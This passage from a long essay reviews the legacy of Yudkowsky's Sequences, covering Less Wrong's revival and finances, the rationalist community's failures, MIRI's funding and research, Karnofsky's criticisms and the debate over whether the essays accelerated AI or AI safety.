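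The author blamed this partly on the kind of people the Sequences attracted, who liked reading, theorising and debating, and preferred to think for a long time before acting. When enough of them gathered, they often did not act at all. With no strong rival cause, AI eventually "sucked all the air out of the room". Many of those who most wanted practical results left for effective altruism, the movement to do good as efficiently as possible, where results were easier to measure. Others decided the site was a waste of time and left to work on their own.

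The essay is more convincing about why the community's projects failed. Volunteers preferred whatever was new and lost interest long before a multi-year project could finish. Outsiders gave most of the credit to the leader, so ordinary members had little reason to help, and the leader ended up doing most of the work too. Members also distrusted outside experts, and could treat someone with rudimentary skills as a guru if nobody else in the group had any. These are much better explanations of why rationalists work badly together than Yudkowsky's, which blamed their habit of objecting.

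The claim about the median member is harder to assess because the author gave no figures for members' success. Members should be compared with similar people who never joined, but the author's description suggests such people are hard to find. The author reported that members had more than twice the general population's rate of diagnosed depression, and that many were talented people who had burned out or dropped out of conventional careers. People like that might have done worse without the community. If Alexander was right about the correlation of 0.1, an observer could not tell a typical member from a typical non-member just by looking, so the author's impression is as consistent with a small benefit as with none.

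Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs Less Wrong, has said that many readers got rich by acting early on what they read there, such as by buying cryptocurrency or shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Lightcone was asking for donations at the time, and it did not count the readers who lost money. Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence about the median reader. Alexander gave a better answer in 2009, when he said he was there because he liked mental clarity and did not want to be the next Bill Gates. Someone with that aim could be satisfied with the Sequences and still look like a failure in the post-mortem.

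### A website with a paid staff

Yudkowsky had thought a karma system might replace him on Less Wrong, and for some years the site relied mostly on karma and volunteers. It attracted many new users, but by late 2016 its members were discussing whether it could be saved.

One of them complained that Yudkowsky had set the site's culture and then left, and that nobody could tell who owned or ran it. Scott Alexander had started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, partly because Less Wrong discouraged talk about politics, and the blog now dwarfed the site he had left. Another member said that the newcomers wanted to debate philosophy without reading the Sequences, and that he had almost stopped commenting because it was no longer rewarding. Yudkowsky had described a similar process in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, in which the people with the best alternatives leave first.

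Karma made some of this worse. One persistent troll created a series of false accounts, had them vote for one another's comments, and used the karma to mass-downvote people he disliked. Moderators could ban the accounts they found but could not reverse the votes, and a former moderator estimated that each new account took the troll about ten seconds. The software was also hard to fix. A volunteer who knew the programming language worked for four to six hours on one trivial feature, estimated that it would take another ten to fifteen, and gave up. Several members wanted to put one person in charge of both the rules and the code.

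A team led by Oliver Habryka relaunched the site in 2017. Lightcone Infrastructure, which grew out of that team, says the team "Revived LessWrong" while still part of CFAR. Lightcone counted 4.2 million unique users in 2025, almost twice as many as in earlier years, and 22 million page views. For 2026 there are only outside estimates. Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, ranked the site 38,129th in the world in January and 33,916th in April.

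Readers still vote on posts, but the paid staff now do much that voting cannot. New material more than tripled in 2025, much of it written by AI in breach of the site's rules, and the staff built tools to sift it. They also recruit writers. In November 2025, 41 people paid to live at Lightcone's campus in Berkeley and publish every day, much as Yudkowsky had during the Sequences. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on Less Wrong that month, and readers gave those posts an average of 50 karma, against 28 for the rest.

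Habryka has estimated that Less Wrong costs more than $1 million a year to run and that advertising would bring in about $40,000. In December 2025 he wrote that Lightcone would probably shut down if it could not raise $1.4 million. He promised to find a good home for the site's content, but did not expect to be willing to run the site for long on a much smaller budget. By June 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations towards a goal of $2 million. In November Lightcone Commons, a new platform for charitable grants, still listed Less Wrong among Lightcone's projects.

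The site no longer depends on Yudkowsky, as he asked, but it now depends heavily on Habryka and his donors. One critic of Lightcone argued that Less Wrong could run on much less money than the organisation spends, and a donor guessed that the community would survive elsewhere in a diminished form, but neither claim has been tested.

The traffic is also poor evidence that people want the art of rationality. According to Habryka, AI chatbots send hundreds or thousands of visitors a day to Less Wrong, recommending it as one of the best places to talk about AI, a subject Yudkowsky banned when the site opened.

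### People who got it wrong

The 2017 post-mortem described a fairly mild case of what Yudkowsky had feared, that somebody would take up his ideas and get them wrong. It alleged that a promoter of rationality had traded on the community's reputation for rigour while spreading misinformation. When critics objected, he thanked them and appeared contrite, then carried on as before. Members were so used to treating the admission of error as a virtue that for a long time nobody checked whether he had changed anything. If that account is right, he had learned the manners of the art without its substance.

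A far worse case is a small group that journalists call the Zizians, after the online name of the blogger at its centre. The group formed on the edges of the Bay Area rationalist community and then turned against it. In 2019 police arrested several members during a protest outside a CFAR gathering. News reports in 2025 linked the group to six deaths since 2022, including those of a landlord in California and a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Prosecutors have charged several people with murder.

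The Sequences did not teach anybody to commit this violence. In 2008 Yudkowsky warned readers to distrust their own reasoning if they concluded that they must harm others for the greater good, because human brains are prone to finding such excuses. The strange theories that the blogger's followers held about the two halves of the brain came from the blogger, not from Yudkowsky. A few violent people among so many readers are very weak evidence of how the essays affect the rest.

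The group had more in common with the community than location, though. Its members shared the belief that the future of the world was at stake and that careful reasoners should follow an argument even when it sounds mad to everyone else. Yudkowsky taught both ideas, and he needed both to get anyone to work on AI risk. His warnings were in the same essays, but a reader could adopt the ambition and skip the warnings.

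## What became of the gamble on AI risk

When Yudkowsky worked out whether 21 months of writing were worth it, he counted only the help that would reach his own cause. The easiest help to trace is money. The Singularity Institute's income had started to grow before the daily essays began. A Less Wrong reader with no ties to the institute went through its tax filings for *SIAI* (2011) and found that donations had risen from 2006 because of a few large donors. Three of them gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel had already given in 2006, so the daily essays can't have won him over.

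The institute's accounts show about $432,000 in gifts for 2009, the year the essays ended. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has figures from the tax filings for later years.

| Year | Donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.76 million | $0.64 million |
| 2013 | $1.33 million | $0.70 million |
| 2016 | $2.28 million | $1.76 million |
| 2017 | $5.85 million | $2.12 million |
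| 2020 | $7.63 million | $7.72 million |
| 2021 | $25.77 million | $6.81 million |
| 2024 | $0.60 million | $6.51 million |

Donations rose by 75 per cent in the year after the essays ended and had tripled by 2013. Yudkowsky would have hoped for such growth, but a lot of the later money came from cryptocurrency. In 2021 an anonymous donor and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave about $20 million between them, more than three quarters of that year's total. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists ten contributors who have each given at least $500,000, four of whom invested in or developed cryptocurrencies. Some of these donors may well have read the Sequences, but the size of their gifts also depended on cryptocurrency prices.

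*SIAI* describes expecting to find mostly small donors, being wrong, and deciding to donate anyway. It also urges other donors to say publicly that they have given, citing Yudkowsky's "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate" as the reason. This is the response Yudkowsky wanted, on a small scale.

The best-documented large donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. On a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu in April 2026, Tallinn said he came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2007 or 2008, as he began looking for something to do after Skype. There were about a thousand essays, mixed in with Hanson's. Tallinn wrote software that put them in order, flagged which of Yudkowsky's cryptic links were worth clicking, and cut off the comments after Yudkowsky's last reply. Eventually he concluded that Yudkowsky could write faster than Tallinn could read, emailed him, and met him in 2009. After that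 he was convinced he had to do something about AI risk.

In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, Tallinn said the argument that persuaded him most was I. J. Good's idea of a self-improving AI, which he had read about in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He thought he could judge it because years of programming had taught him to look for bugs in an argument. Tallinn seems to have already had most of the reasoning skills he needed, so his case is better evidence for the influence of the essays on AI than for Yudkowsky's plan of teaching people to reason first.

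Yudkowsky's gamble could succeed through a single reader, such as Tallinn, even if it failed with nearly all the others. Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched $125,000 of other people's gifts in one early fundraiser, as MIRI announced at the time. In 2020 alone, Tallinn gave MIRI $823,000. He also co-founded two organisations that work on such risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. According to Tallinn, his Cambridge co-founder, Huw Price, had heard the arguments many times but took them seriously only when someone with a practical reputation in software did.

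### From readers to researchers

It is harder to count the people recruited than the money raised. Luke Muehlhauser, who called the Sequences the best tool he knew for creating aspiring rationalists, became an intern at the institute in April 2011 and was running it by November. Nate Soares was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and he became MIRI's executive director in June 2015.

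Some of the recruiting followed the 2009 plan closely. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes a summer programme that CFAR ran for MIRI in 2015 as "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". In 2018 the two organisations held eight workshops for computer scientists, which mixed lessons in rationality with discussion of AI risk. These cases show that people could move from studying rationality to AI research, but not how many did, or how many would have found the subject on their own.

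### The critic who became a funder

In his farewell notice, Yudkowsky had named GiveWell as one of the causes his readers might help. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run it, became the institute's most influential critic. He had been reading Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them, but he still didn't think the institute was a good place to give money.

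Nick Beckstead, commenting under that post, defended long shots with the example of voting. A voter in a swing state has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, but voting there isn't foolish. Beckstead argued that an equally small chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by one per cent could also be worth paying for. Karnofsky answered that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. But he couldn't put any lower limit on the institute's chance of success.

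GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, and Karnofsky (2012) set out his case at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012. He began by supposing that the institute had built what it believed was a Friendly AI, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

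Karnofsky also accused the institute of ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Programmers can likewise make a program that calculates the best action either report it or carry it out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, as nearly all software was, and thought it could help people solve the safety problem before anybody built an agent. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

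Tallinn had already answered the argument about tools in a published exchange with Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He said that somebody need only connect the tool to a simple program that repeatedly queries it for what to do and then does it. Karnofsky replied that hooking a car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Companies now sell AI agents that write software and carry out long tasks by themselves, so turning tools into agents has proved both easy and tempting. But Karnofsky also predicted, largely correctly, that anyone who rushed to build agents would not bother with a theory of Friendliness.

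The criticism most relevant to the Sequences was Karnofsky's view that they didn't show their author was rational, any more than good essays about basketball would show that the writer could play. He had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. He wanted to see impressive achievements, but instead saw an organisation that had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. He also suspected that people who believed they were unusually rational would blame other people's poor reasoning when their arguments failed to persuade. Yudkowsky had blamed donors' scope insensitivity for some of his trouble raising support.

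Muehlhauser, the head of the institute, read a draft and said that he generally agreed. He wrote that the complaints were either correct, especially those about how the institute had been run, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. He listed changes since he arrived, including a donor database, a strategic plan and regular checks on the bank accounts. He added that the institute could have found many of these ideas in a beginner's guide to running nonprofits, and that it had lacked general rationality more than money. Yudkowsky said he had known that he couldn't run an organisation and had left the job to others while he wrote the Sequences, but that they hadn't managed it either. A commenter with long experience of small charities thought the institute was about as incompetent as most of them.

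Both men argued that working out whether a tool would be safe was part of the research the institute wanted to do. That is a reasonable answer, but it broadened the institute's mission, and Karnofsky replied that a broader mission required a more impressive team.

By 2016 Karnofsky was the executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, and in August it gave MIRI $500,000. Open Philanthropy wrote that the judgments behind the grant were mainly those of Karnofsky, Beckstead and another colleague. They had "strong reservations" about the research they had reviewed, which suggests that Karnofsky still wasn't persuaded by MIRI's approach, even though he now supported funding the work. Three larger grants by 2020 brought the total to about $14 million. The grants grew partly because a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding had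 reviewed a MIRI paper very positively. Karnofsky had asked for this kind of outside endorsement in 2012.

### Yudkowsky after the Sequences

Yudkowsky had planned to study mathematics and produce a book. From early 2010 to 2015, he serialized *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long novel in which Harry's adoptive father is a scientist and Harry investigates magic by experiment. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that the novel had been surprisingly good at attracting the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists, the people the institute most wanted to hire.

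MIRI came closest to the plan in April 2013, when it decided to do less public outreach and more mathematics. Open Philanthropy (2013) published a conversation from that October in which Yudkowsky said his next job was to quickly write up the unsolved problems of Friendly AI, and that the first draft might go on Facebook.

The paper that impressed the outside reviewer was "Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, not including Yudkowsky. It addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. But someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi can sensibly give each possible digit one chance in ten, even though the answer is fixed.

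Garrabrant and his colleagues found a way to assign such probabilities by imagining a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Computer programs trade the shares. Every day the procedure sets prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices didn't reflect a pattern that a program could spot, the program could exploit it forever, so the prices must eventually reflect it, and they can do so long before anybody has proved the statements. MIRI wanted a theory like this because an AI that rewrites itself has to reason about programs whose results it hasn't yet calculated. The procedure is much too slow to use.

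In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Its 2019 fundraiser brought in about $600,000, down from $2.5 million two years earlier, and MIRI thought this was partly because donors could no longer judge the work. Secrecy also removed most of the outside checks that Karnofsky had asked for. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI reported in December 2020 that progress on the research it had started in 2017 was slow and that it needed to change course. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research.

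By then Yudkowsky was already campaigning. In April 2023 he posted "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" on Less Wrong. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, and calls for an international ban on building one. On 13 April 2026 Yudkowsky posted "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction", which received 672 points on Less Wrong, more than any of his other posts since the end of 2022. In May he posted again on AI risk, in "Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI".

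Yudkowsky had therefore given up two of his plans from 2009. He had hoped that a successful book would free him to leave public life, but the one he wrote required him to promote its argument in public. His February 2009 plan had also ended with somebody running a Friendly AI, whereas he now wants governments to stop anyone from doing so.

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to think that anybody replaced him on AI. In June 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and complained that nobody else had written one first, even though he had been busy with other things for about five years. He said that agreeing with the list would not make a reader his peer, because a peer could have written it without being asked. This is a harsh test. Plenty of people now work on AI safety, and many of them didn't write his list because they disagree with it.

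### Whether the essays made AI safer or faster

People who credit Yudkowsky with a head start on AI safety can point out that few others were discussing it. Tallinn said in 2011 that the institute's most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem at all, and that the AI developers he spoke to weren't necessarily aware of it. MIRI also contributed substantially to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. Soares has described a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which Tallinn's Future of Life Institute organised, as the point when leading academics began to pay attention. Tallinn and Soares are both close to MIRI, but the sequence from the essays to Tallinn to the conference is well documented.

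The opposing view is that the same writing helped create the companies that are now building dangerous AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about someone who wanted to shut his company down, but he was also in a good position to know why he had helped found it.

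Other links are weaker. Shane Legg commented on one of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays on AI and co-founded DeepMind two years later, but he was already researching machine superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in the 2011 call between Karnofsky and Tallinn. Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said that nobody knew what the bomb looked like, or whether there was one, and that trying to defuse it might set it off. He evidently knew the institute's ideas long before he started a company, but he didn't accept its framework. Evan Hubinger worked for MIRI from 2020 to 2022 and then moved to Anthropic, where he works on safety.

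The essays convinced Tallinn that AI might kill everyone, and he became an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. On Hsu's podcast he said that Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, had for a while hoped to build up a comfortable lead, then stop and use that time to make AI safe. The plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and others were close behind, because a company that slowed down would only drop out of the race. Tallinn also said that leaders who acknowledge the danger find it easier to hire talented people, many of whom take it seriously themselves. If so, the arguments in the essays now help recruit people to build the technology the essays warned about.

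Tallinn put spending on AI at roughly $1 trillion a year and spending on safety at less than $1 billion, though he said it was hard to decide what counts. The essays can't be responsible for much of the AI spending, because large technology companies had their own reasons to build AI and would probably have done so a little later without Yudkowsky. Safety research had few other sources of people or money at the time, so he probably sped it up by a much larger proportion. Whether speeding up both was worthwhile depends on how much the extra safety research has achieved, and MIRI's assessment of its own share was discouraging.

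In April 2026 Tallinn saw a hopeful sign in Anthropic's decision to restrict its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. By December AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research. Two members of the US Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it had not become law, and governments had not agreed on the international treaty that MIRI wants.
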